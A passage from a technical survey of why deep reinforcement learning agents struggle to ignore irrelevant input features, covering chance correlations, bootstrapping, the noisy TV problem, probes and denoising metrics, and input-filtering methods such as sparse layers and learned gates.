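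With 100 samples and six relevant inputs, the excess error is 6/93 (0.065) times the noise variance. Adding 50 irrelevant inputs raises it 20-fold, to 56/43 (1.30) times the noise variance. The learner would then need about 925 samples to bring it back to 0.065.

The formula is proved for this kind of regression, but it cannot fully explain why deep agents fail. With 117 inputs and 300,000 samples, it predicts an excess of only 0.0004 times the noise variance. Yet adding 100 distractors to the 17 relevant dimensions of the cheetah task cut SAC's return after 300,000 steps by 87%. The formula also does not depend on the scale of the distractors, because if a distractor's values are ten times larger, least squares makes its weight ten times smaller. Grooten and colleagues, however, found that SAC's return on HalfCheetah fell as the noise amplitude increased. Chance correlations may be most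 harmful early in training, when the agent has little data and its network has tens of thousands of weights that can fit them.

An agent's samples are also not independent, because each step resembles the last. For two long, unrelated series with step-to-step correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂, the variance of their chance correlation grows by a factor of about

```
(1 + ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₁ρ₂)
```

If both correlations are 0.95, the factor is 19.5, so 100 consecutive steps are equivalent to only about five independent samples. If the distractor is fresh noise at every step, its ρ is 0 and the factor is 1. This might help explain why the smooth distractors in Liu and colleagues' benchmark did more harm than the independent noise in Luo and colleagues' experiments, though neither study tested this explanation.

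Some misleading correlations do not shrink with more data. Liu and colleagues point out that a distractor that rises during an episode becomes correlated with the agent's actions because both change over time. Collecting more episodes only makes the estimate of that correlation more precise. Once a critic has learned how the return depends on the robot's speed, it gains nothing from such a distractor, but before then it may use the distractor as an easy substitute. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a limited budget overvalue these inputs, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

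### Learners with no preference for single inputs

Some learners need far more data than others to discard the same features. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved this for classification. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Such a learner does not favor a rule that uses one feature over one that uses a combination of many.

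Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant learner, there is a problem where the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the total number of inputs, even though the correct label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 is a hundredfold increase, but it only triples the logarithm.

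The L1 penalty has this advantage because it favors rules that rely on few inputs. For example, a rule might put a weight of 10 on one input and 0 on another. If the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, the same rule needs a weight of about 7.07 on each. The sum of the squared weights, which an L2 penalty uses, is 100 in both cases. The sum of the absolute weights, which an L1 penalty uses, rises from 10 to about 14.1, so the L1 penalty is smaller for the version with one input.

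In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 method still made few errors with 1,000 features. The L2 method's error rate quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing, as the number of features grew.

Ng also lists neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, without proof, provided their initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent normal draws of equal variance. Deep agents fit this description only loosely. For example, Grooten and colleagues trained theirs with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the original inputs differently from rotated ones.

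If deep agents were exactly rotationally invariant, rotating their observations would not affect their performance. All seven methods that Luo and colleagues tested did worse when a random matrix mixed the readings with noise. This is evidence against exact invariance, but the matrix may also have stretched some directions and shrunk others, which could lower performance by itself.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with decision-tree models, which split the data on one column at a time, on ordinary prediction problems. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the tree-based models' lead, and adding random columns widened it. Rotating the data hurt the tree-based models much more than it hurt a standard network, as Ng's argument implies. These results make rotational invariance a plausible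 reason that deep agents fail to ignore irrelevant features, but both Ng's theorem and these experiments concern learning from fixed, labeled data.

### A distractor that competes with the bias term

Distractors can slow learning even when data are unlimited. Senapati and Hanna (2026) prove this for a small regression problem in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*. They use regression because training a critic amounts to repeated regression. The target is Y = mX + c, where X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The distractor D is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model predicts w₀ + w₁X + w₂D. The correct weights are w₀ = c, w₁ = m and w₂ = 0.

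Write u = w₀ − c for the error in the bias term w₀. The model's error on one sample is then

```
e = u + (w₁ − m)X + w₂D
```

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of e times that weight's input. The inputs are 1, X and D. X averages 0 and is independent of D, while D averages 1/2 and D² averages 1/3, so

```
average of e · 1 = u + w₂/2
average of e · X = w₁ − m
average of e · D = u/2 + w₂/3
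```

The weight on X learns as if the distractor were absent. The other two weights affect each other, and with step size α their updates are

```
u  ← u  − α (u + w₂/2)
w₂ ← w₂ − α (u/2 + w₂/3)
```

The bias and the distractor's weight are coupled because D is positive on average, so giving it a positive weight raises the average prediction just as a larger bias would. For example, with c = 1, α = 0.01 and both weights starting at zero, the predictions are too low at first, so gradient descent raises both weights. The distractor's weight climbs to about 0.34 after 250 steps, then takes roughly 3,600 more steps to fall to a tenth of that value.

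The speed of convergence depends on the matrix of coefficients in these updates:

```
| 1    1/2 |
| 1/2  1/3 |
```

Its eigenvalues, 1.268 and 0.0657, are the rates at which two separate combinations of u and w₂ shrink. Without the distractor, the bias error shrinks at rate 1, so the slower combination takes 1/0.0657, or about 15, times as long to converge. Halving the error takes about 69 steps at rate 1 and about 1,050 steps at rate 0.0657.

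In the slow direction, the distractor's weight is too high and the bias is too low by about half as much. The two mistakes nearly cancel on average, so the gradient is weak and they add less to the prediction error than the factor of 15 might suggest.

Centering the distractor, by subtracting its average of 1/2, removes the coupling. D − 1/2 averages 0 and its square averages 1/12, so the matrix becomes

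```
| 1    0    |
| 0    1/12 |
```

The bias now learns at full speed, and a distractor weight that starts at zero stays there under these average updates. A weight that starts at any other value shrinks toward zero, but at only a twelfth of the normal rate. Dividing the centered distractor by its standard deviation, about 0.29, raises that to the normal rate.

Centering matters more when there are many distractors. By the same calculation, with 50 independent distractors of this kind and no centering, the slowest direction converges 163 times more slowly than the oracle's. With centering, it is still only 12 times slower. Without centering, the fastest direction also has a rate of 13.6, which limits how large α can be before training becomes unstable.

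These results are proved only for a linear model, but Grooten and colleagues measured a similar effect in a deep agent. They trained SAC on HalfCheetah with noise making up 98% of the features, shifting the noise's mean while keeping its standard deviation at 1.

| Average of the noise | SAC's average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,124 |
| 1 | 3,744 |
| −2 | 419 |
| 4 | −35 |

The constant shift eliminated the entire return, even though it carries no information. One possible reason is the coupling with the bias. Another is that an average of 4 gives each first-layer unit a constant offset, typically four times as large as the fluctuations from the noise. These units output zero whenever their total input is negative, so many would start out always on or always off. Centering would help with both problems, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

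Senapati and Hanna also measured the accuracy of action-values directly, by training DQN on a small task whose true values they could calculate. The task had one relevant input and 20 distractors. In most of the 20 states they checked, the plain DQN's errors were significantly larger than those of a DQN with a learned mask on its inputs. In this task, at least, distractors distorted the agent's values as well as its choice of action.

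### Errors that feed back into the targets

In ordinary regression the targets are fixed. An agent that learns action-values usually builds its targets partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping:

```
target = reward + γ max_{a'} Q(s', x', a')
```

If the estimate Q depends on the distractor x, so does the target, because it is computed from Q at the next step. Suppose a critic is correct except that it adds b · x to the value of every action, where x averages 0 and has a step-to-step correlation of ρ. The next value of x is ρx on average, so the average target contains an error of γρb · x. Even a perfect fit to these targets leaves a weight of γρb on the distractor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, 94% of the weight remains after each round of fitting, and halving it takes about 11 rounds. If x is independent noise at every step, ρ is 0 and the weight disappears after one round.

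Bootstrapping can also amplify a chance correlation. If the stored data make it look as if each unit of x earns an extra reward of η, the critic counts that reward now and expects more of it later, for as long as x persists:

```
b = η + γρb,   so   b = η / (1 − γρ)
```

With the same values of γ and ρ, the critic's weight on x ends up about 17 times η if x is a smooth distractor, but equals η if x is independent noise. This is a second reason to expect smooth distractors to be harder to ignore.

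Errors that differ between actions also inflate the target, because its maximum tends to select whichever action the critic overestimates. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. If the critic's weight on a distractor differs between actions, it adds to these errors. TD3 guards against this overestimation but doesn't remove the distractor's weight.

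The arithmetic is exact for these simplified critics, but the claim that bootstrapping explains much of the return that deep agents lose is a conjecture. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of bootstrapping. An experimenter could do so by training two critics on the same recordings, one with bootstrapped targets and one with the actual returns, and then changing x by hand to see which critic's predictions depend on it more.

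### Changing data and rare rewards

The agent's data change as its policy improves. Grooten and colleagues recorded the real readings of HalfCheetah with an untrained and a trained agent and found that most of them varied much more after training. Distractors with a fixed spread are therefore larger relative to the real readings at the start, when the agent still has to learn which inputs matter. For example, if there are nine distractors with a variance of 1 for each real reading, and the reading's standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 1 during training, its share of the total variance rises from 1% to 10%.

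An agent can get trapped because it needs informative data to discover which inputs are relevant, but it has to use those inputs to reach the states where the data are informative. The shift in the readings has been measured, but the idea that it causes agents to fail is a conjecture.

Sparse reward makes the problem worse, as Luo and colleagues showed with two versions of the cartpole task. One likely reason is that an agent with few successes can rule out few explanations for them. If there are 50 distractors that are each on half the time, about six will be on in all of the agent's first three successes. As far as the agent can tell, any of those six might be necessary for reward. After ten successes, the expected number of distractors that were on every time is 0.05. Before the first success, every reward is zero, so the agent cannot use reward to tell relevant inputs from irrelevant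 ones.

### The noisy TV problem

To cope with sparse reward, many agents receive a bonus for exploring. A common bonus is the error of a model that predicts the next observation, so that the agent seeks out situations it doesn't yet understand. The agent then maximizes

```
total reward = task reward + β · prediction error
```

where β sets the size of the bonus. The error normally shrinks as the model learns. But no model can learn to predict pure noise, so a television showing static keeps paying a bonus for as long as the agent watches it.

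In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) showed that an irrelevant feature can distract agents driven only by curiosity. These agents did surprisingly well in many of the study's 54 environments, including Atari games whose scores they never received. But when the researchers added a television to a 3D maze, along with an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned the task with enough training.

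This failure differs from the others because the bonus changes what the agent is supposed to maximize. The picture on the television does not affect the task reward, but it does affect the total reward, so it is relevant to the problem the agent is solving, and an agent that keeps changing channels may be learning well.

Noise attracts an agent with a prediction-error bonus only if the agent can choose how much of it to receive. Unpredictable distractors that appear in every observation, whatever the agent does, raise the bonus equally for all actions. They can still hide useful differences in the bonus. Fifty independent distractors with a variance of 1 add an average of 50 to the squared prediction error, with a standard deviation of 10. If a new room adds only 1, the agent needs many visits to notice it.

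One defense is to predict only features that help identify which action the agent took, since these should exclude whatever it cannot affect. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested these features, called inverse dynamics features, along with others. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this defense fails when the agent holds the TV's remote control, because its actions then affect the screen. The same paper traces both the problem and the first proposed solution, rewarding the agent for prediction errors that decrease over time, to work by Schmidhuber in 1991.

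Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a recent version of this idea, called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is the improvement:

```
bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now
```

The model's prediction error on static is about the same before and after an update, so the bonus for static is close to zero. The agent gets a bonus for a new room while the model is learning to predict it.

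LPM was tested on a version of MountainCar, in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. The noisy version gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five seeds.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise available |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
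| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The inverse dynamics agent lost most of its coverage, as expected from the remote control argument. LPM lost the least, but without noise it explored less than several other methods. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because LPM's standard deviation was 14.6 percentage points. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, Hou and colleagues found that LPM reached the most places both when one wall showed random pixels and when the agent's view changed to a random photograph whenever it stood idle.

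*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how much prediction error will remain after training, and subtracts that estimate from the prediction-error bonus. For example, static with an error of 1 that will never fall gets a bonus of 0, while a door with an error of 0.6 that the model can eventually eliminate gets a bonus of 0.6. In a small grid world, this method produced a more accurate world model than plain prediction error or visit counts.

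Both methods direct the agent toward what it can learn, which may not be what its task requires. An agent watching a long film with a predictable plot on a television would still make learning progress, even if the film had nothing to do with the task.

### Larger networks and longer training

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to limited network capacity and limited training, and say that sufficiently large policies could learn to ignore the distractors. However, all their agents used networks with two layers of 256 units and trained for 300,000 steps, so their experiments don't show whether a larger network or longer training would help.

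When the observation is a state vector, agents probably don't fail to ignore irrelevant features because their networks are too small. In Grooten and colleagues' humanoid task, where 90% of the input features were noise, TD3 had about a million weights in its actor and an average return of 817. A version with 52,000 weights, which repeatedly removed weak connections and tried new ones, averaged 4,806. The larger network therefore had more capacity than the task required. This doesn't show that widening an ordinary network would be useless, because the methods also differed in how they chose connections. A larger network might help more with images, where capacity can be a limit.

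The case for longer training is stronger. Chance correlations shrink as independent data accumulate, and the distractor's weight in Senapati and Hanna's regression eventually reaches zero. Luo and colleagues found smaller losses after longer training, which is consistent with this, though their distractors also differed from those of Liu and colleagues. However, the extra training has to include new experience, not just more updates on the same stored steps.

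Even two million steps were not enough for SAC to learn the sparse cartpole task with loud noise. An agent that never reaches the reward cannot learn which inputs lead to it, however much data it collects. Longer training also takes a lot of time outside a simulator. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second needs about 14 hours for a million steps. If learning took fifteen times as many steps, the robot would have to run continuously for almost nine days.

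## Measuring what the representation keeps

A full-observation agent can match the oracle agent's return without ignoring the distractors. Its representation may still contain information about them that the agent doesn't use, or the agent may use that information in ways that don't noticeably lower its return.

An agent can use a distractor without lowering its return whenever two actions are equally good. Luo and colleagues construct an optimal policy that takes one of the two actions for one value of the distractor and the other action for another value. For example, suppose a robot can walk around a table on either side in the same number of steps. If it goes left when it sees a duck through the window and right when it doesn't, its route depends on the duck, but its return is still the best achievable. Using the distractor can also lower the return by an amount too small to detect with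 five seeds.

Swaps and gradients test whether an agent uses a distractor. Probes test whether the representation contains it. The denoising factor and nearest neighbors measure how strongly the distractor affects distances between representations.

### Swapping the distractor

*MaDi* (2023), which introduces a method for masking distracting pixels, calls a pixel a distraction in a given state if the optimal policy and values stay the same whatever value the pixel takes. A swap test applies the same idea to a trained agent, which may be far from optimal:

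1. Record observations (s, x) while the agent acts.
2. Keep the task state s and replace the distractor x with a value x₂ from another episode.
3. Give the agent both versions, with exploration noise switched off, and measure how much its action changes.
4. Divide by the average change between two unrelated observations, which removes the units.

```
dependence on x = average |π(s, x) − π(s, x₂)| / average |π(s, x) − π(s₂, x₂)|
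```

Here π(s, x) is the agent's action. The result is 0 if the agent ignores x and about 1 if it responds only to x. If the agent always takes the same action, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined. The same calculation works for the critic's values if the action stays fixed. The two results can differ, because if the critic adds the same multiple of x to every action's value, its estimates change with x but the best action stays the same.

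With images, the experimenter has to re-render every stacked frame with the robot in the same pose against a new background. If the agent has a memory, the experimenter must replace the distractor's whole history. Swapping distractors one at a time can miss a policy that reacts only to a combination of them, so the first swap should replace them all. A small average change can hide a few states in which the distractor reverses the action, so the largest changes are worth reporting too.

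A change in action does not show that the agent loses anything. To measure the cost, an experimenter can replace the distractor throughout an episode and compare returns. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this with the score displayed in Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. Altering the displayed number does not alter the game. They tried four changes:

- resetting the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
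- replacing it with a random number just as often
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changed the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, and some did more damage than others. The agent's dependence on the display could not be seen from its ordinary return.

Part of the damage may have come from showing the network a score that starts at 3,000 and falls, which never happens in normal play. Independent distractors avoid this problem. If x evolves separately from s, any pairing of the two could have come up in training, so a swap doesn't create an unfamiliar input.

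### Gradient sensitivity

A gradient measures how much the action would change if an input changed very slightly. Multiplying it by the input's standard deviation σ makes inputs on different scales comparable:

```
sensitivity to input i = σ_i · average |∂π / ∂x_i|
```

For a single action dimension, one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every input, whereas a swap test needs a separate run for each distractor. Gradients also don't require a simulator that can render the same state twice. But a gradient only measures how the action responds to tiny changes around each observation, so it can understate or overstate an input's effect. If the action is tanh(10x) and x is always −1 or 1, the gradient at both values is less than one ten-millionth, yet swapping x changes the action from almost −1 to almost 1. If the action instead contains the term 0.01 · sin(1000x), that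 term's gradient reaches 10, although the term never changes the action by more than 0.02.

Images add another difficulty, because changing one pixel rarely corresponds to anything that could happen in the scene. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) combines the policy's gradients across all the pixels in each object, then uses the result to decide which parts of an image a world model should learn.

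Researchers often display gradients as a *saliency map*, an image in which the most influential pixels are brightest. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behavior in 11 papers that used various kinds of saliency maps, and only three had further experimental support. One popular claim is that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the bright region did not reliably follow the tunnel. In Amidar, the saliency of the displayed score changed over time in nearly the same way whether or not they had altered the score. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. Gradient-based maps showed similar trends. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's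 behavior rather than to explain it, so a tester could use gradients to choose which features to swap.

### Probing for the distractor

A probe tests whether the representation contains information about the distractor. The experimenter freezes the encoder, records pairs of representations and distractor values, and trains a small network to predict the distractor value from the representation. The experimenter then compares the network's score on held-out episodes with chance.

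Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, trained one probe to predict which of 20 background videos was playing and another to predict the simulator's true state. They used 100,000 steps from 800 episodes, with 80,000 steps for training. A good encoder should make the first probe fail and the second succeed. They scored the background probe by its cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct video. If the videos are equally common, this gives a lower limit on the information in the representation:

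```
information about the background ≥ ln 20 − cross-entropy
```

Guessing uniformly among 20 equally likely values gives a cross-entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so the lower bound on the information in the representation is zero. A cross-entropy of 1.0 would show that the representation contains at least 2.0 of the 3.0 available nats. A high cross-entropy does not prove that the information is absent, because a stronger probe might recover it.

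Dividing the data into training and test sets by whole episodes prevents a probe from seeming to find the background in a representation that doesn't contain it. If steps from one episode go into both sets, the probe can learn to match the robot's movements in that episode to the video that accompanied it. It could then predict the background even from a representation that contained only the robot's state.

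The following example shows how a probe can recover a distractor that the policy ignores. Let the cart's position, the pole's lean and a distractor x each be −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The reward depends on the position and the lean, but the best push is always in the direction of the lean. An encoder outputs three numbers:

```
(position,  lean + x/10,  lean − x/10)
```

The actor averages the second and third numbers. If the lean and x are both 1, these numbers are 1.1 and 0.9, which average to 1. Changing x to −1 makes them 0.9 and 1.1, so the average and the push stay the same. A probe can recover x exactly by subtracting the third number from the second and multiplying by 5. The swap test correctly gives 0 because x doesn't affect the push, and the probe is correctly 100% accurate because the representation still contains x. Looking for outputs that the actor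 ignores would not have shown that it ignores x, because it uses both outputs that contain x.

Trained networks can retain information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. When they started from random word representations, accuracy fell to about 63% for both.

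They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but probes could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information and did the task equally well.

These results suggest running the same probe on an untrained encoder as a control in reinforcement learning. A random network can preserve much of its input, so x may be recoverable after training only because it was recoverable before. If the probe does equally well on both encoders, training has not made x harder to recover. Ravichander and colleagues also suggest suppressing the information and checking whether performance drops. If performance holds, the network did not need the information. A drop is harder to interpret,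 because the suppression may have damaged something else.

### The denoising factor

A probe treats a faint trace of the distractor and a dominant one alike if it can recover both. Luo and colleagues wanted a measure of how well an encoder filters out distractors, because most studies of the methods they examined had reported only final returns. Their *denoising factor* compares two kinds of pairs:

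- A **positive pair** is two observations with the same task state and independently drawn distractors.
- A **negative pair** is two observations drawn independently from the agent's experience, which usually differ in both.

Let Pos be the average distance between the representations in a positive pair, and Neg the average distance in a negative pair. Then

```
DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)
```

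The factor is 1 if changing the distractor never moves the representation. It is 0 if changing the distractor alone moves the representation as far as changing the whole observation, as it does for an encoder that outputs only x. Pos/Neg = (1 − DF)/(1 + DF), so a factor of 0.5 means a new distractor moves the representation a third as far as a new observation. Luo and colleagues drew 16 positive and 16 negative examples for each observation and used Euclidean distance.

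An encoder can look perfectly invariant to irrelevant features even if it has also discarded the information the task requires. The table compares four encoders on the cart example, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Encoder output | Probe for x | Probe for lean | DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| position, lean | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| position, lean + x/10, lean − x/10 | 100% | 100% | 0.87 |
| always 0 | 50% | 50% | undefined |
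| position only | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The encoder that always outputs 0 passes every check for the distractor. Swapping x has no effect on its output, its gradient is zero and the probe does no better than chance. The denoising factor detects this total collapse because both distances are zero, but it misses the partial collapse in the last row. Changing x never moves that encoder's output, so Pos is 0. Two independent observations differ in position half of the time, and those positions are 2 apart, so Neg averages 1. The factor is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, the same as for a perfect encoder, although an actor that receives only the position will push the wrong way half of the time. A factor of 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for perfect denoising, and every test of invariance needs a second probe for the relevant features.

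The second probe also needs care, because an encoder can be right to drop part of the true state. In the Reacher task, rotating the arm and the target together around the arm's base does not change the best actions. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* describes an encoder that placed such rotated scenes close together. A probe for the arm's absolute angle might do badly on this encoder, but the agent needs the angle between the arm and the target.

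The factor also depends on the policy that collected the observations. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can greatly inflate it by revisiting similar states often under varying noise. Too little variety in the task states can lower it. If a robot has fallen over and lies still, its task states are nearly the same, so negative pairs are almost as close together as positive ones. Comparing the factors of two agents that behave differently is therefore unreliable.

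### The isolated encoder

Even on identical data, a high denoising factor does not show which part of the training removed the distractor, because an encoder often learns from several losses at once. These can include the critic's error, reward prediction error, and a *metric loss*, which makes the distance between two representations match how differently the two situations behave.

Luo and colleagues separate these influences by training two encoders side by side. An ordinary SAC agent uses the first encoder to act and learn, and it collects all the data. The second encoder, which they call *isolated*, learns from the same data using only the loss under study and does not affect the agent's actions. If the loss requires a model that predicts the next representation, they train that model on the isolated encoder's output but prevent its errors from changing the encoder. They then measure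 the isolated encoder's denoising factor. The same kind of agent collects the data for every loss, so differences in the factor are much easier to attribute to the losses. In this setting, metric losses gave some denoising, but less than training the encoder to predict its own next representation.

No actor uses the isolated encoder, so this procedure cannot show whether the representation is good enough for control. It also misses any benefit that comes only from combining two losses, unless the experimenter trains the isolated encoder on both.

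### Nearest neighbors and return

Another way to examine a representation is to check which observations it places close together. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* compares DreamerV3 with a new method, VIBES, which learns to predict rewards and its own next representation instead of reconstructing images. Both agents learned the two Realistic ManiSkill tasks, and each episode used one of the 88 room scenes.

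For each of six seeds, the researchers encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes and rescaled each dimension of the representation to a comparable spread. They then found each frame's five nearest neighbors in other episodes, since consecutive frames within an episode are almost identical, and calculated the share that had the same background scene as the original frame. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1/88, or 1.1%. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

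| Task | Measure | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | Neighbors with the same scene | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 40.9% ± 7.1 |
| | Return | 562 ± 69 | 607 ± 10 |
| Turn Faucet | Neighbors with the same scene | 5.6% ± 2.4 | 41.0% ± 7.1 |
| | Return | 757 ± 76 | 851 ± 70 |

DreamerV3's 41% is close to the highest score to expect, which is about 43%. A frame can have a neighbor with the same scene only if that scene appears in another of the 50 episodes. If the simulator picks scenes independently and with equal probability, the chance that none of the other 49 episodes has the same scene is (87/88)⁴⁹, or 57%, which leaves a 43% chance of a match. When a matching scene was available, DreamerV3's nearest neighbors almost always came from episodes with that scene, even if the gripper and cube were in different positions. VIBES grouped frames mainly by the positions of the gripper and cube,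 although its score was still five to seven times the level expected by chance.

In these figures, the rescaling gives a faint trace of the background in its own dimension as much weight as a strong signal in another. The same trace would barely affect the denoising factor with plain Euclidean distance, so the two measures can rank encoders differently.

Despite this contrast, the returns did not differ significantly (p = 0.25 on Lift Cube and 0.11 on Turn Faucet), and DreamerV3 had the higher average on both tasks. With only six seeds, the true difference could still be sizable. Based on the reported intervals, DreamerV3's advantage could be from about −45 to 135 points on Lift Cube and from −25 to 210 on Turn Faucet. But the results do not suggest that organizing its representation by background made DreamerV3 worse at these tasks.

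An agent can therefore achieve good control without an invariant representation, at least when the backgrounds are still and familiar from training. The collapsed encoder shows that invariance doesn't guarantee good control either. Measuring return shows how well an agent performs in these scenes, and swapping the background shows whether it affects the agent's actions. Nearest-neighbor scores can't replace either test, because DreamerV3's actor may ignore background information that its encoder keeps.

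Discarding the background may still save capacity. The DreamerV3 agent in the table had 10.5 million learned parameters, compared with 3.3 million for VIBES. A DreamerV3 agent with 0.7 million averaged only 435 on Lift Cube and 105 on Turn Faucet, which could be because a small network lacks room to represent both the scene and the task. This is weak evidence, however, because shrinking a network can hurt performance for other reasons, and the researchers did not report a nearest-neighbor score for the small agent.

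Harder distractions may also make invariance more valuable. On the Distracting Control Suite, with moving videos that the agents had not seen in training, VIBES averaged 701 and DreamerV3 averaged 277. The methods also differ in other ways, so this gap cannot be attributed to invariance alone. A more direct test would train several encoders with the same architecture to different levels of invariance, confirm with a probe that each still encodes the task state, and compare their returns on familiar and new backgrounds.

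## Filtering the inputs

An input that never reaches the network cannot mislead it. An input filter multiplies each input x_i by a number m_i before the network receives it:

```
filtered input_i = m_i · x_i
```

The input passes unchanged if m_i is 1 and is removed if m_i is 0. A hard mask uses only these two values, while a soft mask can also use anything between them. Methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to set the mask, which determines which relevant inputs they might wrongly remove.

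### Sparse input layers

An early filter for deep agents, from 2023, removes single connections instead of whole inputs. In an ordinary dense network, each input connects to every unit in the first layer. Grooten and colleagues start with a random 20% of these connections in the actor and the critics, which gives each input about 51 connections to the 256 units. Their method, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), then trains the network as usual and changes the connections every 1,000 steps:

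1. Delete the 5% of existing connections with the smallest absolute weights.
2. Add the same number of connections in random places, each with a weight of 0.
3. Clear the optimizer's stored averages for the deleted connections, so that a connection that grows back starts afresh.

When 90% of the inputs to HalfCheetah are noise, the actor's first layer has 8,704 connections, and each rewiring step deletes about 435 of them and adds as many new ones. Only about one new connection in ten lands on a real reading, so the filtering comes from the deletions. The weight of a connection to a useful reading tends to receive consistent updates and grow, while the weight of a connection to noise gets pushed in both directions and stays near zero, so that connection is soon deleted. Grooten and colleagues found that connections shifted from the noise to the real readings during training. A few of the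 17 real readings also lost connections, which suggests that the agent could do without them.

On the humanoid with 90% noise, TD3 with ANF averaged a return of 4,968, compared with 817 for dense TD3. Its actor had about a quarter as many weights, and its return was similar to that of ordinary agents trained without noise. The gains at this noise level were much smaller on the other tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, TD3 with ANF averaged 11,086 and dense TD3 averaged 9,453. ANF performed poorly on the humanoid at higher noise levels.

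Part of the humanoid result comes from having fewer connections to the noise. A fixed, random sparse layer also did better than dense TD3, though clearly worse than ANF.

Grooten and colleagues also made the noise harder to ignore:

- **Louder noise.** On HalfCheetah, SAC with ANF earned almost as much with a noise standard deviation of 16 as plain SAC earned with a standard deviation of 1.
- **Imitating noise.** Drawing the noise from the real readings' histograms considerably lowered the returns of both ANF and dense TD3, but ANF stayed well ahead.
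- **Shuffled inputs.** Returns dropped each time the inputs changed places. ANF recovered faster than the dense networks, perhaps because it still had some connections to inputs that had previously carried noise.
- **Off-center noise.** With 98% noise, moving the noise's average from 0 to 4 cut the return of SAC with ANF from 9,250 to 637, so the inputs still need centering.

The deletion rule also depends on the inputs' units. If a position is in millimeters instead of meters, its weight has to be a thousand times smaller to have the same effect, so ANF is more likely to delete it. The inputs should therefore be on similar scales. In all of these tests, the noise was independent from one step to the next, so the results don't show how well ANF handles distractors that change smoothly.

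Later work extended the method to agents that learn from preferences. In this setting, a person compares two clips of behavior, and a reward model learns to predict which one the person prefers. Irrelevant inputs can mislead both the reward model and the agent, so Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, gave both sparse input layers. Using a sparse layer in only one of them worked significantly worse. In the reward model, they added new connections where the gradient was largest, which worked better than adding them at random. Across five simulated tasks, with preferences supplied by a program instead of people, the method matched or beat fixed sparse layers and an L1 penalty.

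According to *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers first used sparse networks to make agents smaller and faster, and more recently to train larger networks and keep them able to learn. The paper also cites a broad comparison in which gradually pruning a network consistently beat dropping and regrowing connections. The best pattern of connections may depend on how the rest of the network learns. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ranking of five sparse networks depended on whether their hidden weights were fixed or learned.

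### A learned gate on each input

Senapati and Hanna use a soft mask with one adjustable number, θ_i, for each input:

```
filtered input_i = g_i · x_i        with g_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_i))
```

Every θ_i starts at 0, so every gate g_i starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the gates along with the weights, using the agent's ordinary loss. The gates do not depend on the observation, so they suit a state vector in which the same inputs are always irrelevant.

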